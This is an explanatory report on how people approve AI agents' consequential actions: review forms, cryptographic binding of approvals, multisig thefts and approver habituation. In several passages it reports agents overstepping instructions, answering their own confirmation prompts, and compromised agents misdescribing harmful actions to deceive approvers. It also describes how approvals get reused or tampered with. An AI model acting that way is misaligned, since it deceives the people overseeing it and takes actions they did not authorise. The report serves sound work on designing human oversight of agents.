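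| Shown with the problem and answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer. Participants found it helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation, so approvers' preferences are a bad basis for choosing a format. Arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. In Palod and colleagues' figures, both this format and the summary improved judgments of right and wrong answers, the summary by smaller margins, although they say only this format did. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point difference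 between the top and bottom rows could easily be due to chance.

Showing full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, so this result is also less damning than the paper's conclusion that full reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. The effect would be useful if it carried over to agents' requests. But an agent may work for hours before it asks for approval, and the practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found displayed reasoning useful only when they could keep up with it and make sense of it.

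In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make such records easier to check. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using an agent that searches the web. In the first, participants used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer, most often because the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it could not find. Only half of the affected participants noticed the estimate.

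The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 65% of the wrong results as wrong when they saw a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, compared with 39% when they saw a flowchart of its steps. The formats were tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong results often said that the process looked reasonable. Restoring from a backup is also a sensible way to repair a database, so a reasonable process is weak evidence that a particular rebuild should be approved.

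The third study combined the checklist and assumptions with the full record. Participants judged 37 of 48 results correctly, against 35 of 48 with the ordinary record, and they found errors about 40 seconds faster. But when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This may be because the researchers ticked requirements according to the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly believed that it had met one, participants saw a green tick. In interviews with 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar and Passi found a similar habit of treating test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct.

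Together, these studies support showing approvers the best reason to refuse, ticks that come only from systems other than the agent, and a list of requirements and assumptions rather than a narrative. None of them tested that combination, and most of the participants were reviewing work that could do no harm. It is also unclear how much detail to add. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes an experiment in which developers would review an agent's code changes alone, with the original instruction, with a short rationale, or with the full record of the session. Until someone runs it, a company can keep the form to one screen and link each fact to its source. Approvers may also miss things when they split their attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and its live actions, which often made them miss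 actions.

### Giving each approver a different question

The shop could ask one approver what data the rebuild would destroy and the other whether a less destructive repair would work, instead of asking both whether the rebuild "looks fine". Specific questions encourage targeted checks. In the programming experiment, participants who made targeted checks fixed 26 of 40 defects, while those who made only generic ones fixed none of 23. Better programmers may have thought of better checks, so giving a weaker reviewer a specific question might help less than these figures suggest.

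Dividing the review among the approvers would also have suited the Revlon payment, where all three people asked the same question, whether the principal was set to go to the wash account. If the bank had asked the manager how much money would leave the bank, he could not have answered from the email.

The drawback of dividing the questions is that each possible fault has one reader instead of two. In the nurses' simulation trial, pairs who both checked everything caught 77.7% of errors. By that figure, dividing the questions helps only if the narrower task raises one reader's catch rate above 77.7%. Some faults will also fall outside every question. If one bad request in ten has such a fault, each reader has to catch more than 86% of the faults within their own question to match the pairs' rate.

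A stronger objection is that nobody then judges the action as a whole. Suppose the backup is recent, the command is correct and no smaller repair will work. Three specialists can each give a sound answer, and the shop still goes offline for 40 minutes in the busiest hour of its annual sale. The form includes all these facts, but none of its questions require an approver to weigh them together.

The remedy is to divide the checking among the approvers but have each of them judge the whole request. Each approver answers one assigned question with a figure or a piece of evidence, then separately answers whether the action should run now, given everything on the form. They answer without seeing one another's replies, and any refusal stops the request. The lead approver then reads all the answers, looks for conflicts between them, and gives the final approval. This takes the lead about as long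 as a full review, so the company saves time only on the other approvers.

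## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

An approver can read an accurate form, judge it well and still authorise something they never agreed to. The screen may show one action while the approver signs another. The action may change after approval, or wait for weeks until the reasons for approving it no longer hold. Someone may also use one approval twice. Agents can do this even without an attacker. If a payment service is slow to respond, for example, an agent may repeat an approved $600 refund, and the customer receives $1,200.

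The remedy is binding, which means tying an approval to one exact action so that the approval is void if the action changes. The costliest lessons about binding come from cryptocurrency wallets that release money only after several people have signed, under the same k-of-n rules that a company might set for its agents. In two recent thefts, thieves took the money even though the required number of people had signed.

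### Bybit: the signers saw a different transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The wallet required three signatures, and all three were valid. The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer who worked on the wallet software and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The signers saw a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

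Requiring five signatures would probably have changed nothing, because all five people would have looked at the same page and would have tended to miss the same things.

The signers could also have checked the request on the small hardware devices that held their keys, which can display what they are about to sign. An investigator told *Communications of the ACM* that the signers approved without verifying the full details there. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, also fault the signers for trusting the web page, but add that the data on such a device was hard for a person to read, so the altered request was easy to mistake for the real one. That second point is more useful for designing a sign-off rule, because telling people to look harder at text they cannot interpret achieves little.

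Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet, limited to the kinds of transfer Bybit needed, could have shown its signers a readable message. They also think an internal service that checked each transaction against fixed policies might have stopped the theft. Both ideas apply to agents. A harness can offer the agent a short list of operations with named fields instead of raw commands, which makes requests easier to display. It can also refuse any request outside policy, no matter how many signatures the request has.

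### Drift: the approvals never expired

Drift Protocol, a trading platform on the Solana cryptocurrency network, lost an estimated $285 million on 1 April 2026, according to *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Drift later listed losses of $295.7 million. Any two of five designated people could approve administrative actions.

The thieves posed as a trading firm and spent months getting to know Drift's staff. They then got two of the five to sign transactions that, unknown to the signers, handed over control of the platform. An ordinary Solana transaction expires after roughly 90 seconds, but these used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) reports that the transactions ran weeks later. Drift's system had no delay before administrative actions took effect, so the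 thieves emptied the platform within minutes.

Here the two people had signed exactly what ran, so checking for changes would not have helped. An expiry time would have forced the thieves to use both signatures soon after getting them. A delay would have given the three people who had not signed a chance to see the handover and stop it. Either control could still have failed, because the two signers might have been fooled into signing again, and the other three might not have read an alert about the handover.

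Crowell & Moring recommend a delay of 24 to 72 hours between approval and execution for major actions, and suggest requiring a majority of signers, such as 3-of-5. To get a third signature, the attackers would have had to deceive one more person, perhaps only a modest obstacle for a group that had already spent half a year on the project. Drift says its relaunched platform will enforce delays with real-time alerts on critical administrative actions and disable non-expiring approvals. Signers will also have to verify each transaction's content outside the main signing screen.

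Drift (2026) reports that investigators attributed the theft to a North Korean group, and the FBI blamed another North Korean group for the Bybit theft. Few companies will face attackers this patient, but an honest agent can also act on a stale approval, and a faulty approval page can mislead people even if no one has tampered with it.

### Digests and signatures

Binding relies on two standard tools from cryptography. The first is the digest, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, from a single command to an entire database, into a 64-character string. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest, so comparing digests is enough to tell whether two files match. Digests are not secret, and anyone who has the file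 can compute one.

A digital signature links a digest to a person's key. Each approver has a private key, which stays on their phone or hardware device, and a matching public key, which they can give to anyone. The device uses the private key to produce a signature for one digest, and anyone with the public key can confirm that this private key signed this digest. If somebody attaches the signature to a different action, the digest doesn't match and the check fails.

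A typed "yes" in a chat window does not identify the action it approves. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that European payment rules dealt with a similar weakness years ago. The code that a customer enters to approve a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code.

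### The procedure for deleting a database

Suppose the online shop's administrators refused to rebuild the database from the three-day-old backup and instead approved the version that kept the old copy. Staff then copied the 2,870 missing orders into the new database. Two weeks later, on 19 December, the agent proposes to delete the old copy, now named "orders_old", to free space. The deletion needs two approvals.

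1. The harness writes the action in a fixed form, with the same fields in the same order every time: the operation, the server, the name "orders_old", the database's permanent ID and a new request number. The ID is there because somebody could later give the same name to another database.
2. The harness computes the digest of this form. If the action runs a script, the form includes a digest of the script too.
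3. A program that the agent cannot change builds the approval page from the form and sends it to the administrators' phones. Anything the agent wrote appears separately, labelled as the agent's explanation.
4. Each administrator who agrees signs the digest.
5. The action waits for 24 hours. The whole database team and the warehouse manager receive an alert, and any one of them can cancel.
6. When the wait ends, the executor takes the stored action, not a fresh copy from the agent, and computes its digest again. It checks both signatures and confirms that the new database still holds all the copied orders.
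7. The executor marks the approval as used, then deletes the old database.
8. If the action has not run within 26 hours of the second signature, the approval expires.

In symbols, let *d* be the digest that the approvers signed, *H* the digest function, and *U* the set of digests already used. The executor may run an action *a* at time *t* only if

$$H(a) = d, \qquad d \notin U, \qquad V(d) \ge k, \qquad t_0 + \Delta \le t \le t_0 + E$$

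Here *V*(*d*) is the number of different approvers with a valid signature on *d*, *k* is the number required, and *t*₀ is when the last required signature arrived. The delay Δ is 24 hours and the lifetime *E* is 26 hours, which leaves a two-hour window for the deletion. The lifetime must be longer than the delay, or no action can run.

Requiring signatures from different approvers stops one person from meeting the requirement by signing twice. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this with three registered signers and 1,000 events in each scenario. Its checker rejected every event that had too few signatures and caught attempts to count one signer's key twice.

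The executor marks the approval as used before it runs the action. If it deleted the database first and crashed before recording the approval as used, the approval would still look valid. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, also limits each approval to one exact call, and a failed call still uses it up. The drawback is that approvers have to sign again after a harmless failure. For the $600 refund, requiring a new approval is right because a person can first check whether the customer already has the money.

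Step 6 checks a fact about the world as well as the command. *Guarded Commits* (2026) argues for this kind of check and binds each approval to the evidence the reviewer saw, the version of the policy in force and the route by which the action runs. GitHub can cancel an approval when somebody adds code, but it doesn't tie the approval to the evidence behind it. If a reviewer approved a change because all its tests passed, the approval would still stand even if the same tests later failed.

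Agents are prone to this problem because they often act on an approval they saw some time ago. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that two widely used agent toolkits, LangChain and OpenHands, run approved calls without rereading the approval or the state of the outside system. It proposes a single-use reservation that covers one exact effect, expires, and is valid only if the facts it depends on still hold when the action runs. In tests with LangChain, the added check refused 28 changes that the ordinary toolkit would have made without valid authority.

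An approval's conditions can be too strict. If an approval required the shop's total number of orders to stay the same, the next order would void it. The condition in step 6 is better because it requires only that all 2,870 copied orders be present, so ordinary business does not affect it.

### Choosing the expiry and the delay

Stripe's 14-day limit and Snowflake's three-day limit apply to requests waiting for approval. An approval already given needs its own time limit. A short limit is safer, but approvers who keep their keys on offline devices may be unable to finish signing in 90 seconds, which is one reason non-expiring transactions exist. EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026) reports on a proposal to abolish them across the Solana network, which would require companies that sign offline to change how they work. A company whose approvers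 sign on their phones can let approvals expire within minutes for actions that run without a delay.

A day's delay does little harm when the action is deleting an old copy, but it would make no sense for a repair that brings the shop back online, so the company can set the delay by type of action. Drift's thieves went for control of the system first, and an attacker who gains that control can remove every other delay. The company should therefore give the longest delay to changes in who controls the system.

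Letting any one person cancel an action also lets any one person obstruct it. This is usually acceptable because a cancelled request can be resubmitted the next day with an explanation, while a deleted database cannot be restored. The alert has to state the action's effect plainly, because "Request 4471 approved" will not remind the warehouse manager that some returns were never copied across.

### Tests of binding with AI agents

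Telling an agent to ask for confirmation first is the easiest alternative, but it failed in Jing's tests. The models permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations, including cases in which they did ask, because Jing assumed that an agent working alone would answer its own question. This way of counting is harsh, but it suits any system in which the agent can write to the channel meant for the answer.

In tests of Jing's own approval system, security depended heavily on how approvals were bound to actions. An early version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run. Across 31 tests, having the executor check the file's exact bytes raised the share of tampering blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. An early version also let an approval work more than once and blocked only 77.8% of reuse attempts. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100%.

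Jing found neither flaw when reviewing the design. The reusable approval was especially hard to notice because each use looked like an ordinary success in the records. A company can test for this flaw by approving a harmless action, such as creating an empty file, and trying to run it twice on the same approval.

The complete system refused 6 of 54 sound tasks, or 11.1% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 22.2%). All six refusals came from the sandbox, a separate layer that limits where an agent can write. Binding did not cause them, since the approval gate refused none of these tasks. The gate's policy allowed work in folders that the sandbox blocked, so the system approved some tasks and then refused to run them. Using the same list of folders for both should remove most of these refusals.

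Kodathala and colleagues compared several kinds of approval in 27,108 scripted trials. When an approval covered a whole session instead of one action, attempts to change the action afterwards or reuse the approval succeeded every time. None succeeded against their own system, which follows much the same procedure as the one above. As they note, this is expected, because a correct check on a digest either passes or fails. Their system's own processing adds about seven milliseconds to each approval, which is too little delay to be a reason against binding approvals to specific actions.

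Many agent products still don't ensure that the approved action is the one that runs. The same researchers examined ten toolkits for building agents and could measure in eight whether the approved action stayed fixed. It did in three and partly did in one. In the other four, someone with access to the paused task, its stored history or a later processing step could change what ran. In five toolkits, restoring an earlier saved state let a single approval run the action twice. By their reading, none of the ten produced a signed record that an outsider could verify. These findings cover the default features of 2026 versions, and a careful team can build the missing checks itself. A company buying an agent with an "approval step" should ask which checks it includes.

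### Tests of the approval page

The page that approvers read matters less than binding the approval to the action when the agent is honest, but much more when the agent is mistaken or under an attacker's influence. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page with a button labelled "Save draft" that actually sends a payment. An approval request built from the label would describe saving a draft. The paper's card is built from the pending action, so it shows the payment, the recipient and the amount.

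In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a compromised agent described a harmful action as the one its user had requested. The deception worked 54% of the time when the approver read the agent's description, and 3% of the time when it read a card built from the action itself. The 3% is a best case, because this approver was a program that compared the card with the task perfectly. A second simulated approver accepted the agent's explanation whenever one appeared, and the deception worked on it just as often with the card as without. Removing the explanation from the card reduced that rate to 5%.

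The researchers also gave the requests to 15 current language models acting as approvers:

| What the model read | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| A card built from the action | 98% | 16% |

The 16% refusal rate is mostly due to placeholder text that the researchers used where a real message would go. The models cited it in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would be about 2%. Unlike the gullible simulated approver, the models did about as well with the agent's explanation on the card as without it. For a company that uses AI reviewers, building the request from the action may therefore matter more than which model reads it.

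In these experiments, a separate phone was not measurably better than a trusted page on the agent's own computer. But the researchers never tampered with that computer's display, which is the case a phone is meant to cover. Even with a phone, the approver still depends on the web page to show the right action, because the standard passkeys that Kodathala and colleagues used sign a digest without displaying the action. Their mathematical proof that an action runs only if the approver agreed to it assumes that the page shows the action correctly, as Bybit's signers did. For the few actions that could ruin a company, a second program, maintained by different people, should decode the action and display it separately.

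### Binding preserves a bad judgment exactly

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, show how a request can describe an action exactly and still mislead. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file named "report.csv". The recipient is approved and the file is the one that will be sent, but the agent built it from the raw invoices.

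The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four approval pages.

| What the page showed | Bad requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
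| The same facts, with a statement linking the earlier steps to the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Seeing the exact action helped, but people still approved more than two in five of the bad requests. A system that binds each approval to the exact action would have carried out those requests. Most of the further improvement came from adding the instructions and the history. The gain from linking the facts together could be due to chance, and even with the best page, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests. Far fewer than half of the requests that real approvers see are bad, so these rates will not carry over directly. The study does show that a form for sending a file should state where its contents came from.

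Improvements credited to signatures can also come from other checks. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested agents that passed a task's requirements from one to another while an attacker interfered. Adding signed records and a program that verified the final decision cut unsafe outcomes from 69.4% to 9.0%. The signatures alone defeated one kind of interference completely, but signing a wrong requirement only ensures that the next agent receives it unchanged. For the other kinds of interference, the verifier caught decisions that broke the requirements, often by making the system stop without an answer. The system also stopped this way in 39.6% of runs with no attacker.

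The Revlon payment would have passed every check in the procedure except possibly the delay. A digest would have guaranteed only that the software used the settings the three people at Citibank had agreed on. A rebuild approved by two administrators who wrongly trust the nightly backup would also pass. Rechecking facts at execution helps only with facts that somebody thought to list. The delay gives other people time to notice what the approvers missed.

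## Keeping approvers from approving by habit

Binding an approval to an exact action gives little protection if the approver clicked "approve" without reading. People who answer many similar requests tend to start doing this, and in the largest test of it with an AI agent, most participants missed a request they should have refused.

### The Claude Code study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people with software as approvers of an agent's commands. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, long asked users by default before running a command or modifying a file. Users approved 97% of these prompts. When the agent showed them a plan for approval instead, they rejected 39% of the plans.

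The 97% alone doesn't show whether users were careless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

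The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed flat.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
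|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person stops 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. So people did worse on the commands the classifier missed, perhaps because those looked the most ordinary.

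At that rate, having people review every command takes a lot of work. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, they would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one that the classifier had allowed.

The rule for combining the two answers matters far more than the extra half point. If a company let one person overrule its classifier, only 137 of the 937 commands the classifier blocked, or about 15%, would have stayed blocked, because the testers approved the other 800. Real users would probably look harder at a command that arrives with a warning, but companies shouldn't assume they would look hard enough. For consequential actions, the classifier's refusal should stand unless several people overturn it.

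If testers missed dangerous commands independently of one another, two together would stop about a quarter of the commands, and it would take about fifteen to match the classifier by stopping 89%. With social loafing, it would take even more.

### How far to trust the comparison

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. People may read more closely when their own work is at risk. Each prompt also had just one approver, so the study didn't directly test pairs. The decline over a session is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report choosing the position of the planted command at random. Testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the group that saw the planted command late may have contained more of them.

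Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product when it published the figures. It was announcing that the classifier, which it calls auto mode, would replace manual approval as the default on most of its subscription plans. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier let through, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

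The classifier's 89% came from clearly dangerous commands. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test on real ones, where Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few actions, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The requester is well placed to catch this kind of mistake. It would help if the requester's prompt read "Did you ask for this deletion?" and other approvers judged whether the deletion was safe.

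Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions that its safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm the agent did in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

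This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage falls even though no one is safer. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model's grades can be wrong.

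Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these doubts to reverse easily. It is good evidence against asking one busy person to approve every command, but much weaker evidence about two database administrators who see three unusual requests a week. Anthropic itself still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Why approvers stop reading

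Habituation is the decline in a person's response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of developers, cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated security warnings over time. In the survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, so choosing careful approvers will not solve the problem. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. If a system relaxes its rules because a user has approved the last fifty requests, it could be removing checks for someone who has stopped paying attention.

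Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same drift in public software projects. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

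Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a careful reader has less to comment on when the code is better, and updates to the agents during the study may have improved their code. The researchers did not measure code quality directly and acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

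Problems are also easier to miss when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner. Approvers of agent requests are in the same position, since nearly every request they open is sound.

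A trial with far more bad requests fits this pattern. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven, over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The two experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, so the rarity of bad requests may explain only part of the gap. Still, an experiment in which a third or a half of the requests are bad will probably overstate how well human approvers perform at work.

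Time pressure and lopsided incentives also discourage approvers from reading requests. A slow approver hears complaints the same day, while one who lets through a bad request may never learn that it was bad.

### Judges who approve search warrants

In the United States, police usually need a judge's approval to search a home. The officer is the requester, and the judge is an independent approver who can legally refuse. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) studied 33,465 reviews in Utah's electronic warrant system, which records when a judge opens an application and decides on it.

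Judges took a median of 3 minutes 3 seconds to review an application. The median was 2 minutes 50 seconds for approvals and 6 minutes 54 seconds for refusals, and one approval in ten took less than a minute. Leaving out drink-driving cases, which are short and formulaic, raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. Judges eventually approved 98% of the applications that police did not withdraw.

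The time a judge spent on an application was almost unrelated to its length (a correlation of 0.069, where 1 is a perfect match). One judge approved a no-knock night-time search in 46 seconds, though the application contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument. Reading all of it in that time would require about 3,500 words a minute, roughly fifteen times an adult's usual speed.

Utah's judiciary disputes the study. It told KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026) that the data contained inaccuracies and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. Most of that disagreement may come from using different kinds of average. A few very long reviews can raise the mean to 12 minutes even if half the reviews take three minutes or less. The researchers' own mean was nearly 23 minutes,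 or about 9 minutes after they removed 17 extreme cases.

### Doctors who sign insurance denials

The American health insurer Cigna used an algorithm to flag claims in which a test or treatment did not match the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, according to ProPublica, which obtained internal records with The Capitol Forum. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

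Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

The feedback the doctors received was almost entirely about speed. A monthly scorecard showed them how fast they had cleared these cases. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so a wrong denial would rarely come back to the doctor who signed it. A later ProPublica report, reprinted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, describes similar pressure on doctors handling requests that needed real judgment. Dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding in advance whether to cover a treatment, and medical directors complained that they could not do the job well in that time.

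The insurance case is the closer parallel to AI agents, because software proposed the decision and a person's signature made it official. The warrant case is more worrying in one respect, because the judges were independent, well qualified and free to refuse, yet many still approved warrants faster than they could have read them.

### Fewer requests and automated screening

Yan's trial suggests that sending approvers fewer requests does not automatically make them better at judging the rest. One group approved every action. For a second group, a model allowed the actions it classified as safe and sent the other ten to the approvers, including all seven that overstepped. A third group set rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

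| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overstepping actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

With screening, people spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but they didn't block more of the bad actions. Seven of the ten prompts they saw were for bad actions, and they still approved nearly half of those. The rules did worst because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions when the assistant asked.

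Eighteen prompts are too few for much habituation to develop, so the trial could not show the main benefit of a shorter list. Some of the overstepping was also mild. More than four in five people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed it. Yan also added people to the third group after the random assignment had ended. The result should still worry a company that plans to screen requests and let one person decide the rest.

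Shorter lists also make people less likely to switch approval off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its permission prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the problem, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything. The online shop's administrators cannot switch approval off themselves, but they can press their managers to, and they would have a good argument if they got 200 prompts a day.

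Automated screening has the best measured results of any remedy, provided the screener can refuse an action without human approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways to reduce approval fatigue and identifies risk-based screening as the only promising way to get both few prompts and strong security. "Always allow" buttons reduce prompts by quietly widening the agent's permissions. Automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if the sandbox's limits are set correctly.

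Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually keeps working and tries a safer way to do the task. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. For the shop's most consequential actions, two people should always have to approve whatever the classifier allows.

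### Approving plans instead of commands

Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they engage with plans more than with single commands. The rate doesn't show that they catch more danger, because someone may reject a safe plan if they prefer a different design. Anthropic also did not plant dangerous plans to measure how many of them users stopped.

Approving a plan is not enough, because people in the everyday-tasks experiment often trusted flawed plans, and the agent could go wrong even with a perfect one. Plans are therefore most useful for replacing the many prompts about routine steps. For example, an agent might plan to read the logs, test two repairs and, if neither works, rebuild the database. One person can approve the first two steps together, but the rebuild should still go to the approvers as a separate request that includes the exact command.

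### Varied prompts, written reasons and workload caps

These three remedies are popular, but there is little evidence of how much they raise the catch rate for agents' requests.

Of the ways to keep approvers from approving by habit, varying how a request looks has the best support, which comes from research on computer security warnings. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that people's visual response to a warning dropped quickly with repetition, but dropped less when the warning kept changing its appearance. The study measured attention, and an approver can notice a request without judging it well. Moving the fields around would also make an approval form harder to read. It would be more sensible to keep the layout fixed and put whatever is unusual about the request at the top, such as "This deletes 2,870 orders".

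Having to write a reason makes an approver pause. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that some groups wanted Utah's law to make judges explain in writing why they approved a warrant. If this requirement fails for agent actions, it will probably be because approvers copy the agent's summary. When de Figueiredo and colleagues read a sample of approved warrants, they found many with errors or confusing language, most often because the judge seemed to have reused the officer's exact words. It is harder to fake a specific fact that the approver has to look up, such as the date of the last successful test restore in the backup service. The company should ask for this fact for both approvals and refusals, because approving becomes quicker if only refusals need a reason.

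A workload cap limits how many requests one person may answer in a sitting or a day. Anthropic's figures for command prompts suggest that, at best, a cap would keep approvers catching near 17% of dangerous commands instead of letting the rate fall to 5% over a session, if repetition causes that decline. Because they would still miss about five in six, a cap is a sensible addition to a short list of well-described requests but a poor substitute for it.

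Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, having a second person inspect long runs of approvals by the same reviewer, and showing reviewers their own approval rates beside the defects found later. They did not test these ideas. Showing reviewers the defects would at least give them feedback that was missing at Cigna, where doctors saw their speed every month but little else about their work. A company that measures how quickly its administrators answer should also tell each of them which of their approvals turned out badly, and should not penalize them for taking time to check a doubtful request.

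### When a high approval rate is a good sign

An approver who accepts nearly everything may be doing the job perfectly, because nearly everything may be sound. Utah's police have reason to submit only applications that will pass, and most commands from a good coding agent are harmless. The approval rate is in fact almost useless for telling careful approvers from careless ones. If a share *b* of requests is bad, approvers catch a share *c* of those, and they wrongly refuse a share *f* of the sound ones, the approval rate is

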